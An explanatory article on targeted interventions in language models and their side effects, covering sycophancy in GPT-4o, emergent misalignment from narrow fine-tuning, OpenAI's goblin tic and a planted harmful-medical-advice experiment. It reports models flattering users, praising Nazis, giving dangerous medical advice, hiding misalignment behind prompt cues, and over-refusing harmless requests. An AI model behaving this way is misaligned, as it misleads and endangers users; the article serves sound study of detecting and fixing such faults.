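# Targeted interventions on language model behaviour and their side effects

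## What is a targeted intervention, and what counts as a side effect?

A targeted intervention on a language model is a change meant to alter one behaviour, called the target behaviour, and leave everything else as it was. Developers often make such changes, for example to stop a chatbot flattering its users or to shorten its answers. Anything else that the intervention changes is a side effect (also called a "collateral effect" or "collateral damage" in research papers).

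A change that Anthropic made to Claude Code, its programming tool, in April 2026 illustrates a targeted intervention with a side effect. The company was about to release Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length, so it added a line to the tool's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's input. The line capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final answers at 100 words unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. Then, while investigating user complaints that turned out to have several causes, engineers removed lines of the prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the line four days after shipping it. The line was meant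 to reduce verbosity, but it also lowered coding quality somewhat, and the first tests were too narrow to detect this.

### Where behaviour forms and where one can intervene

A language model acquires its behaviour in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. The common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers combine these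 stages differently and save versions of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. Finally, the deployment prompt is placed before every conversation and does not change the weights.

A fault can enter at any stage. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one introduced during reinforcement learning, which uses many reward signals with different weightings. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The new model validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions. No deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, and small-scale tests with users had looked good. OpenAI first patched the system prompt and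 then restored the previous version of the model.

Neither remedy corrected the reward, though the reward was a suspected cause. A developer can act in roughly five places. One is the training data, where the developer can delete or relabel the examples that teach the behaviour. Training data attribution, which scores training examples by how much each contributed to a behaviour, helps to find them. Another is the reward, where the developer can correct a signal or change its weighting.

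Researchers can also act on the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes while processing text. To detect a property in the activations, they fit a probe, which is a simple classifier or direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns, without labels, to break activations down into many directions, called features, many of which a person can interpret as a concept. Activation steering adds a chosen direction, the steering vector, to the activations while the model runs. Developers can also edit the weights directly or train them further. They can add guardrails, which are controls outside the weights, such as a system prompt or a classifier that screens inputs and outputs.

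An explanation of an unwanted behaviour is useful for repair when it identifies a lever, which is something at one of these places that a developer can change to alter the behaviour. For example, "the click-based reward outweighs the accuracy reward" identifies a lever, if it is true, but "the model is too agreeable" does not.

### When a difference counts as a shift

Models vary from run to run, so there has to be a rule for saying that a behaviour has changed at all. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, give a simple one. Take a sequence of checkpoints M₀, M₁, …, where each results from applying an intervention to the one before. Choose a behaviour metric B, a number that states how often or how strongly a model shows the behaviour on a fixed set of prompts. The change at step t is

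ΔB(Mₜ) = B(Mₜ) − B(Mₜ₋₁),

and a behavioural shift has occurred if |ΔB(Mₜ)| > ε, where ε is a threshold that suits the metric and the application.

Their example is a model that answers medical questions. The metric is the percentage of urgent cases in which it recommends immediate medical help. The original model scores 85%, a version with extra medical training scores 90%, and the same version under a prompt for step-by-step reasoning scores 20%. With ε at 10 percentage points, the rise of 5 points is no shift and the fall of 70 points is. (They count a new prompt as producing a new checkpoint, which is looser than the usual sense of a saved set of weights.)

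Researchers need to set the threshold before anyone sees the results, since otherwise they could raise it to exclude an unwelcome result. The threshold also has to be larger than the differences caused by sampling noise. For a behaviour that occurs about half the time, two independent samples of 100 answers from an unchanged model will differ by more than 3 percentage points more often than not.

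A shift can meet this definition even if the intervention's specific content didn't cause it, because any further training changes a model somewhat. Ciaperoni and colleagues therefore ask for a placebo model, which is given matched training without the suspected cause. In their own medical-advice experiment, the placebo model had the same training set-up, but with correct advice in place of harmful advice. If the placebo model shifts too, general drift is a likely explanation.

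### The goal as a constrained problem

The same apparatus gives a precise statement of what a targeted intervention is for. Let B₀ measure the target behaviour, here something unwanted, and let B₁, …, Bₙ measure everything else that matters. Starting from model M, the developer looks for a changed model M′ such that

- B₀(M′) ≤ τ, where τ is the highest acceptable rate of the target behaviour;
- for every k from 1 to n, Bₖ has worsened by no more than a stated tolerance εₖ.

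No list of metrics covers every side effect, so a partial remedy is to also limit how much the model's outputs change overall. The usual limit is on the KL divergence, which measures how much one model's output probabilities differ from another's. For distributions P and Q over the next token, it is Σ P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)], which is zero when the two are identical. The KL divergence reflects changes that nobody thought to test for, but it doesn't show whether those changes are harmful.

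Researchers already work this way, though often with a single constraint. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) steered GPT-4o along SAE features, using the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%. A limit on incoherence protects fluency but not other abilities, such as arithmetic.

Most interventions have a setting that can be adjusted, such as the steering strength, the number of training steps or the share of the data removed. Each value of the setting produces some change in the target and some damage elsewhere, and plotting these pairs gives a trade-off curve. Sometimes one intervention does less damage for any given change in the target, so it is the clear choice. More often the curves cross, and which intervention is better depends on how much damage the developer can accept.

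An invented example shows the problem with a single score. A model agrees with users' false claims 40% of the time, and its developer wants to reduce that to 15% or less. Fix A applies a steering vector to reduce agreement. Fix B retrains the model after removing flattering examples from its training data. The developer also tracks coding performance, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) and how often the model disputes true claims.

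| Metric | Before | Limit | Fix A | Fix B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a false claim (target) | 40% | at most 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Solves coding tasks | 71% | at least 69% | 66% | 70% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 3% | at most 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Disputes a true claim | 5% | at most 8% | 17% | 7% |

Fix A changes the target behaviour more than Fix B does, but it breaks two limits, while Fix B stays within all of them. Fix A has made the model contrary rather than accurate. If the developer halved Fix A's steering strength and got 21% on the target and 9% on disputing true claims, it would miss the goal and still break a limit.

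A single score would have hidden this. If each point of improvement on the target counts as +1 and each point of damage as −1, Fix A scores 32 − 18 = 14 and Fix B scores 26 − 4 = 22. If improvement on the target counts triple, Fix A leads by 78 to 74, so the ranking depends on how improvement and damage are weighted. If the developer needed the target below 10%, neither fix as tested would be enough.

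### Why side effects are to be expected

A language model uses the same weights to produce every answer, whereas a conventional program often keeps separate functions in separate places. The model's internal directions also often affect many behaviours, so training on one task changes parts that other tasks use. The training signal is ambiguous too, because examples about one topic can fit a narrow lesson ("write this kind of code") as well as much wider ones ("be careless", "mean harm").

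The best-known illustration is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly bad examples produces broadly bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and gave no warning. The resulting model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the original rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48, so the measured rate depends a good deal on the choice of questions. The broad effect largely disappeared when the training prompts framed the same code as material for a security course.

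OpenAI researchers then produced the same effect with other kinds of training data. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice, which answered a request for ways to make money quickly with "Rob a bank." Wang and colleagues, reporting the same research, compared SAE features before and after training and found ten that strongly controlled the behaviour. The most effective feature activates on text from morally dubious characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made such answers less frequent.

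Nadaf went further and removed a small set of such directions from a 14-billion-parameter model's activations throughout fine-tuning. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. But the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach also disappeared. The result comes from one author and one model, but it is a clear example of a wanted and an unwanted behaviour depending on the same internal directions.

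Researchers disagree about how general that machinery is. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that directions extracted from models trained on medical and on financial advice were similar, but that the direction from insecure code was almost unrelated to the medical one. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model worse. A test prompt's distance from the training data, measured in the original model's activations, did predict how harmful the answer would be after training. Closer prompts got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm over 12 combinations of model and dataset. On this view, the damage is uneven and partly predictable, and prompts that resemble the training data deserve the most testing.

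Emergent misalignment isn't inevitable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models, and that in most cases stopping the training early avoided it while keeping over 90% of performance on the trained task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect sensitive to surface properties of the data. Models seemed to recover instantly after a few good examples, but much of this apparent recovery was due to differences in response length.

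A real change in behaviour still appeared in a later, more controlled test. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 test items, leaving out items from the domain of the training data. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained placebo models on the same prompts with good answers. The placebo models' behaviour barely changed, so the bad answers caused the misbehaviour, rather than further training as such. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ sharply in which misbehaviours had increased.

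### Lost ability, changed conduct and hidden survival

There are different kinds of side effects, and a test for one can easily miss another. One kind is lost ability, where the model does something less well than before or can no longer do it, as with the drop in coding performance in Claude Code. A grader may mistake lost ability for malice, for example when a model garbles a medical answer because it has become worse at medicine. Domingues and colleagues therefore measure capability and coherence separately from misbehaviour.

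A change in conduct leaves the model's ability in place. The model could still give its old answers, but its tone shifts, it refuses more or less often, or it becomes less honest. One example is the sycophantic GPT-4o, whose results on OpenAI's evaluations of mathematics, coding and general chat generally looked good. A model that refuses everything scores perfectly on any test that counts harmful answers, so Domingues and colleagues report the refusal rate next to the rate of misbehaviour.

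The remaining problem is hidden survival, where the target behaviour persists in contexts that nobody tested. Strictly speaking, this is an incomplete fix rather than a side effect, but it should be counted alongside side effects because the intervention has changed where the behaviour appears and so made it harder to find.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a side effect can be rare on standard questions but much more common when the prompt resembles the training data. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, which had been proposed as a remedy for emergent misalignment. Fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix. They then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string, as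 in code. With this prompt, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

Training on good data after the bad data has the same weakness. OpenAI had used 120 examples of secure code to bring a model trained on insecure code back to 0% misalignment on its set of open-ended questions. Dubiński and colleagues instead used up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation and still found misalignment when prompts contained code-related cues. Even the security-course version of the original experiment, which had looked safe in 2025, produced significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the test prompts included a statement that the task was for educational purposes. However, Dubiński and colleagues also found that such remedies often lower the rate of bad answers even when the cue is present.

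## How does an explanation of a behavioural change point to something that can be fixed?

A developer can look for what produced an unwanted behaviour and change that, rather than train over the behaviour with good examples. Researchers disagree about whether the search is worth the effort compared with trying one fix after another, but two cases from 2026 show how it works. OpenAI traced an odd verbal habit in its commercial models to a reward. Ciaperoni and colleagues deliberately gave a small model a harmful habit and then looked for what had changed inside the model.

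### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of the creatures asked them to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't state the starting rates, and it didn't find the increases especially alarming at the time.

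With GPT-5.4 the increase was larger, and this time staff noticed that the creatures were especially common under one personality setting. A personality in ChatGPT is a ready-made system prompt that sets the tone of the answers. The one called "Nerdy" asked for a playful and wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". It accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it:

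(66.7 ÷ 2.5) / (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78.

OpenAI took this as evidence against a general internet trend as the cause, since a trend would have spread more evenly across settings. But the figure wasn't yet enough to identify a fault in training, because any model might mention goblins a few times when a prompt demands playful language.

OpenAI next audited the rewards. With help from Codex, its coding agent, it took answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. Comparing within a task matters because some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, invite creatures and might also happen to earn high rewards. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score the answers with creatures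 higher, though OpenAI doesn't say by how much.

This explained the goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but goblins were also becoming more common without that prompt, when the reward didn't apply. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. To use invented numbers, mentions might have gone from 4% to 8% of answers with the prompt, and from 0.05% to 0.1% without it. Both are doublings, but few users would notice the second in their own conversations. Such a habit is also hard to catch by deliberate manual testing. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes about an hour of trying prompts on OpenAI's models, with and without the Codex system prompt, without managing to elicit a goblin in basic single-turn chat.

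OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward favoured a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mentioned creatures, so the model mentioned them more often. The company then used model-written answers for supervised fine-tuning, which reinforced the habit. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

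### Which finding justified which fix

OpenAI acted at four places, and each finding supports a different one.

Goblin mentions were concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which justified retiring it. OpenAI did so in mid-March 2026, and mentions then fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. Retiring the personality could not eliminate the mentions, because it didn't change the model's weights. If Nerdy's users had instead got answers with the ordinary rate of goblin mentions, about 34% of all mentions would have remained.

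The audit justified removing the reward signal from later training, and the search of the fine-tuning data justified filtering out examples with creature words. Neither change could help GPT-5.5, because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, as one would expect if the habit had already entered its training data.

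For GPT-5.5, OpenAI had only the prompt left to change. When employees noticed the goblins while testing the model in Codex, the company added a line to the tool's standing instructions. The software developer Willison (2026) published its wording on 28 April: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", with an exception where they are clearly relevant to the user's request. Public amusement at this line seems to have led OpenAI to publish its explanation, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). The company also supplied a command that starts Codex without the line, for users who wanted the creature references back.

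OpenAI reports no measurement of side effects for any of these fixes, though each has an obvious possible one. Filtering by word can remove useful examples about folklore or wildlife along with the tic, and the remark about frogs suggests that OpenAI knew this. Removing the reward might make models worse at adopting a playful tone when users ask for one. The Codex instruction covers all animals, far more than the tics OpenAI had found, so the model might handle test data for a veterinary clinic's software awkwardly, for example. A developer could check this in an afternoon by running the same animal-related tasks with and without the instruction.

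The post also doesn't report how often goblins appear in the output of a model that OpenAI trained from the start with the reward removed and the data filtered. So the only public evidence that these two fixes work is the reasoning that led to them.

### Did the reward alone spread the habit?

OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread from Nerdy training to everything else. A direct test would need a control model trained without the reward.

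Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a related experiment on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned each model on answers that all mentioned a goblin, with the same system prompt for every example, and then measured how often it mentioned goblins under that prompt and others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant.", the habit spread widely, and Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit hardly spread, and the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under the training prompt than under the others.

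Zhao and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that appears without special instructions, which influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt close to the default changes this shared persona, while training under a more distant prompt has a more local effect. To measure closeness, they averaged a model's activations over 10,000 web texts, once with a given prompt and once with none, and took the angle between the two averages. The greater the distance before training, the more narrowly the behaviour stayed with its prompt afterwards, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama across 15 training prompts and four behaviours. That is strong enough to rank prompts by risk but, as they acknowledge, not to predict how far a particular behaviour will spread.

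Earlier training affected how far the behaviour spread beyond the prompt it was trained under. In another set of runs, a model that learned to mention goblins while trained only under a special prompt mentioned them in 0.4% of answers when that prompt was absent. When the model had first learned to mention them without any system prompt, the same training left the rate at 68.0%. The first round alone had produced 46.4%, so the second added more than 21 points outside its own prompt, compared with almost nothing when there was no first round.

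The right fix depends on why the goblins spread. If rewarding them under the Nerdy prompt is enough to spread them, removing the reward is the essential fix. If they spread mainly because the model had already learned them from model-written answers as part of its default style, filtering the fine-tuning data matters at least as much. The results for small models favour the second explanation. But Zhao and colleagues put a goblin into every training example and used supervised fine-tuning for this test, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning and saw the two rates rise together. OpenAI sensibly applied both fixes, so nobody outside the company can tell which one was needed.

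Zhao and colleagues also turned their explanation into a lever. They added a penalty to training that keeps the model's answers without a system prompt close to what they were before. The quantity that training minimises becomes

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + E[ KL( f₀(· | s, x) ‖ f_θ(· | s, x) ) ],

where L_task is the ordinary training loss under the special prompt, f₀ is the original model, f_θ is the model in training, s is the default prompt and the average E runs over user requests x. The Llama model's rate of goblins under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%, while the rate under the training prompt stayed about the same, at 64.0%. A developer who uses this penalty doesn't need to know in advance that goblins are the thing to look for. It can't remove a habit that f₀ already has, though, and so would have done nothing for a model whose earlier training had taught it goblins.

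### Following a change in medical advice into the model

OpenAI could trace the goblins through its rewards and data because it owned both. Ciaperoni and colleagues started from the model instead. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model with 24 layers, on harmful medical advice that played down symptoms and discouraged people from seeking help. The experiment therefore demonstrates a method on a fault they planted themselves, rather than diagnosing an unknown one.

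The target behaviour was the failure to recommend urgent care when a situation called for it. A keyword search counted how many answers to 93 prompts describing urgent situations recommended immediate help. The rate fell from 29.0% in the original model to 10.8% after fine-tuning, a drop of 18.3 points (95% confidence interval 8.6 to 29.0). The placebo model, trained on correct medical advice, reached 36.6%, which was not a statistically significant rise. So the harmful content of the advice caused the drop, not further medical training as such. By this measure, even the original model did not recommend immediate help in more than two thirds of the urgent situations.

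Ciaperoni and colleagues then examined which words in a prompt influenced the model's output. They used integrated gradients, a method that moves from a blank input to the real one in small steps and adds up how strongly the output responds to each word along the way. In an example prompt, "headache" had the highest score in the fine-tuned model. To isolate what fine-tuning had changed, they subtracted the original model's scores and found that "mild" had gained the most influence. "Mild" came first again in three repetitions of the training.

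Centred kernel alignment, computed layer by layer, showed where in the network the two models differed. For each layer, this measure takes the pattern of similarities among one model's activations for a set of prompts and scores how well it matches the other model's pattern, with 1 for a perfect match. The early layers hardly differed. The largest difference was at layer 22, the third-to-last, and rewording the prompts or repeating the training gave nearly the same differences across layers.

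A difference between two models may have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. Activation patching tests this by copying activations from one model into a second model as it runs, and checking whether the second starts to behave like the first. Ciaperoni and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at layer 22 with the original model's at each step of generating an answer. They also patched the fine-tuned model's activations into the original model, and patched the placebo model.

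| Model that receives the patch | Source of the layer-22 activations | Urgent-care rate before | Rate with the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on harmful advice | Original model | 10.8% | 22.6% |
| Original model | Model trained on harmful advice | 29.0% | 10.8% |
| Placebo model | Original model | 36.6% | 28.0% |

The patch recovered roughly two thirds of the lost urgent-care advice. The same patch at layer 3 recovered none, with a rate of 7.5%.

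Patching is a test and hardly a remedy, since it requires the original model to run alongside the faulty one, and anyone who has the original could simply use it. The candidate remedy was steering. The researchers collected both models' answers to 400 medical prompts and trained a probe on layer-22 activations to tell them apart, which it did with over 90% accuracy. The probe supplies a direction ŵ in the space of activations. While the fine-tuned model wrote its answers, they subtracted a multiple of this direction at every step,

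h′ = h − αŵ, with α = 15,

where h is the activation vector at layer 22. The example answers that they print shift from unsafe towards appropriate advice, with no change to the weights.

The researchers also looked for something they could change in the training data. For one harmful answer, they computed the gradient, the direction in which training on that answer would push the weights, and compared it with the gradient of every fine-tuning example. The closest match described shortness of breath and jaw discomfort, possible signs of a heart attack, and attributed them to anxiety or muscle strain. Most of the other nine closest matches also advised delay. This suggests a set of examples to remove, but the researchers didn't retrain the model without them.

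### What a usable explanation has to establish

Ciaperoni and colleagues set out ten requirements for explaining a change between two versions of a model. The one most relevant to fixing the change is operability. An explanation is operable if it identifies a small set of factors that people can act on, for example by selecting data or adding a guardrail, "with minimal collateral degradation".

An explanation must also distinguish correlational evidence from causal evidence. Correlational evidence shows that something changed together with the behaviour. The word "mild", the difference at layer 22 and the similar training examples are all correlational. Causal evidence comes from changing the suspected factor and seeing whether the behaviour changes too, as in patching and steering.

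By this standard, most of OpenAI's evidence about the goblins is correlational. The reward audit compares answers that the model happened to write, and the parallel rise with and without the Nerdy prompt is a pattern over time. Retiring the personality was an intervention, but it removed the context in which the habit appeared most, so the drop that followed is weak evidence about what training had done. The diagnosis is still plausible, because anyone who understands reinforcement learning would expect a reward that gives higher scores to answers with goblins to produce more goblins. The fixes were also easy enough to apply without a controlled experiment. The evidence would need to be stronger if removing the reward risked losing something valuable.

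For their own case, Ciaperoni and colleagues compile the findings in a "transition report", meant to accompany a model update. It gives the two versions, the metric, the size of the shift, and whether each finding is correlational or causal. It also lists what nobody has examined, which here is the point in training when the shift began. A company could use such a report to hold back an update, or later to explain an incident. Ciaperoni and colleagues note that the report doesn't establish compliance with any law.

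### Weak points in the medical case

The transition report recommends steering at layer 22 as a mitigation, or selecting the training data more carefully. It describes the steering as a single direction in a single layer with no change to the weights, but even an intervention this small can have large effects. Ciaperoni and colleagues report only example answers from the steered model, not its urgent-care rate, and they didn't test it on any unrelated ability. Operability requires minimal damage to other behaviours, and their demonstration provides no evidence of whether steering meets that requirement.

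There is reason to expect some damage from subtracting the direction, because the probe learned to tell the two models' answers apart, and those answers may differ in length, tone or vocabulary as well as in safety. If they do, the subtraction would alter all of these. A first test would be to steer the placebo model in the same way and check whether it still gives good advice. A second would be to ask the steered model harmless medical questions, in case it recommends emergency care when none is needed.

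The placebo model's rate fell after patching from 36.6% to 28.0%, or from 34 of the 93 prompts to 26. Ciaperoni and colleagues note that the patch did not significantly increase the rate, and take this to confirm that its benefit is specific to the harmful model. But to check for side effects, we need to know whether the patch made a healthy model worse. The confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 20.4 points to a gain of 2.2, so the result is compatible both with no harm and with the loss of urgent advice in a fifth of all emergencies. With only 93 prompts, the absence of a significant drop is weak evidence of safety. A rough calculation from the width of that interval suggests that an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 8.6 points would require about 330 prompts.

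All three rows of the patching table fit a simpler account, in which the patch makes any model behave more like the one that supplied the activations. The harmful model moved up towards the original's 29.0%, the placebo model moved down to almost the same figure, and the original fell to exactly the harmful model's rate. Only two layers follow layer 22, which leaves little computation to change the effect of the copied activations. Layer 3 is a poor comparison because the fine-tuned model still has 21 layers in which to restore its own behaviour. On this reading, the patch undoes whatever fine-tuning did, good or bad, and layer 22 is special mainly because it comes late.

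Ciaperoni and colleagues recognise part of this problem. In three larger models, their measure pointed to the very last layer, and they note that patching there "trivially reproduces the reference outputs". An adjusted version of the measure pointed to layer 13 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Patching there is a more informative test, and it brought the answers closer to the original model's and raised the safety score another language model gave them. In Qwen3-4B, the adjusted measure pointed to layer 15 of 36, but patching there produced several degenerate answers, so the researchers moved to layer 13. This was the only case in the study where they found damage from an intervention, and they found it by reading the outputs.

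Patching can be more useful to a developer when it compares places that imply different fixes. In their goblin models, Zhao and colleagues compared the system prompt with the short marker that opens the assistant's turn, which is the same in every conversation. Where the habit had stayed with its training prompt, restoring the original activations at the system prompt removed much of it. In the model trained as a "helpful assistant", whose habit had spread, it was restoring them at the shared marker that removed much of the habit. A developer who finds the second pattern has reason to think that changing or retiring the prompt won't be enough.

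### From cause to lever

The two cases and the experiments on small models suggest that the kind of cause an investigation finds roughly corresponds to the fix it supports. Knowing the cause also helps in choosing what to test after the fix, because the fix tends to damage whatever else used the same data, reward, direction or prompt.

| Cause found | Lever | Side effect most worth testing | Access needed |
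|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples contain the behaviour | Delete, relabel or rewrite them | Loss of legitimate uses and of other skills the examples taught | Training data, and the means to retrain |
| A reward term favours the behaviour | Remove, correct or reweight the term | Loss of the quality the term was meant to encourage; lower general ability | The reward, and the means to retrain |
| An internal direction carries the behaviour | Steer along it, or edit the weights | Incoherence, loss of unrelated abilities, harm to a placebo model | Activations or weights |
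| A context triggers the behaviour | Change or retire the prompt; add an instruction or a filter | Avoidance of the subject where it is relevant; survival under other prompts | The prompt and the outputs |

An explanation may point to the right kind of intervention, but that intervention may still be too weak. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes an attempt to control sycophancy during preference training by adding a term to the reward. Raising the term's weight reduced sycophancy to roughly its level before preference training, but no further. At large weights, accuracy on general benchmarks began to fall while sycophancy stayed the same. The researchers attribute this to the preference data containing too little signal about sycophancy for the term to act on.

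Which rows someone can use depends on their access to the model. A developer who controls the training can correct data and rewards without looking at activations, as OpenAI did. A customer who reaches the model only through an interface cannot use the first three rows. According to Ciaperoni and colleagues, that customer can still change the system prompt, the rules for retrieving documents, the routing of requests (to a different model, for instance) and the guardrails. The customer's explanation is also coarser, since an outsider can link a behaviour to wordings and topics but not to layers.

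Ciaperoni and colleagues tried this kind of outside analysis on Llama-3.1-8B, using only its text output. They added the clause "but it's probably something serious" to each urgent prompt. The original model recommended urgent care significantly more often with the clause, but the version trained on harmful advice stayed close to its starting rate of 2.2%. A placebo model trained on creative writing showed no significant response to the clause either, and the data couldn't distinguish it from the harmful-advice model. The insensitivity therefore can't be attributed to the harmful advice. Outsiders rarely have a placebo model, so they are more likely to make that mistake.

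The result also suggests that a few words in the prompt are unlikely to repair the medical model. A stronger instruction can do more, but it may not fully restore the original behaviour. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and without a system prompt it accepted 100% of them. An explicit instruction to refuse such requests lowered the rate to 26.2%, whereas the original model accepted none with or without the instruction.

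## How are side effects measured?

Researchers usually look for side effects by running the original and changed models on the same standard tests and comparing the scores. This can miss damage if the tests are too easy or too small, or if nobody has written a test for the behaviour that changed.

### The standard tests

MMLU tests knowledge with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to college chemistry. It works well for detecting the loss of a field of knowledge, for example when a developer tries to remove dangerous biology and the model loses chemistry too. But the model only has to choose one of four letters, so its prose could become rude, rambling or evasive without changing the score.

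GSM8K's test set has 1,319 school-level maths word problems. Each takes several steps, and a mistake in any step usually makes the final answer wrong, so the score tends to drop when an intervention makes a model slightly incoherent. The score can also drop when the model's mathematical ability is unaffected, because many graders look for the final number in a fixed place and mark a correct answer wrong if the model has changed its format.

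IFEval tests instruction following with roughly 500 prompts containing instructions that a short program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. These checks don't test whether the response makes sense.

The best-known test for over-refusal is XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that never refuses would get a perfect score. FalseReject is a newer set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) combined it with harmful requests from another set, so its test covered both over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests. All such tests use single requests, so a model that passes them may still become preachy or start to refuse halfway through a long conversation.

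Developers can also measure the KL divergence between the two models on prompts that have nothing to do with the target behaviour. However, its size is a poor guide to harm. Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to mix two cleaning products, and the original model gives 90% probability to "No" and 10% to "Yes". If an intervention changes this to 80% and 20%, the dangerous answer has become twice as likely, but the KL divergence is only

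0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.04.

If the intervention instead swaps the probabilities of "Certainly" and "Sure" at the start of an answer, from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%, the KL divergence is about 1.76, nearly 50 times as large, although the change is harmless. The average over many prompts can also hide a drastic change on a few of them. A low KL divergence is therefore evidence mainly that behaviour on common prompts has changed little, and a high one is a reason to read the outputs.

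Several of these tests are now too easy for the strongest models. Leading models have scored about 95% on GSM8K and 90% on MMLU since 2024, and errors in the answer key account for part of the remaining gap on MMLU. A model that can solve competition problems could lose much of its mathematical ability before it failed at school arithmetic. Similarly, a model could become noticeably more cautious and still answer the question about the Python process. The tests remain useful for the small open models that most published experiments use.

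A test is most sensitive to damage when the original model only just succeeds on many of the questions. A developer can therefore use harder benchmarks, or select questions that the original model answers correctly in, say, 30% to 70% of attempts. The runs used to select questions have to be separate from those used for the comparison. If questions are selected because the model did well on them in one run, it will on average do worse on them in the next, even if the model hasn't changed.

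### How large a loss can a test detect?

Suppose a model solves 1,055 of the 1,319 questions in GSM8K, or 80%. The questions are a sample of all the school problems that someone could have written, so the score is an estimate. Its standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/1319) ≈ 1.1 percentage points,

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, or about ±2.2 points.

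Under one simple rule, a changed model fails only if its interval does not overlap the original's. Say the changed model solves 1,015 questions, a loss of 3 points. Its interval runs from 74.7% to 79.2%, which overlaps the original's interval of 77.8% to 82.1%, so the model passes. The loss would have to reach about 4.4 points for the model to fail.

The rule ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. Most questions are easy for both models or too hard for both, and these contribute nothing to the difference between them. Suppose the changed model fails b = 80 questions that the original solved, and solves c = 40 that the original failed. The loss is (b − c)/n, which is again 3 points, but its standard error is

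SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n ≈ 0.8 points.

The 95% interval for the loss now runs from 1.4 to 4.7 points. It excludes zero, so the paired comparison detects the damage.

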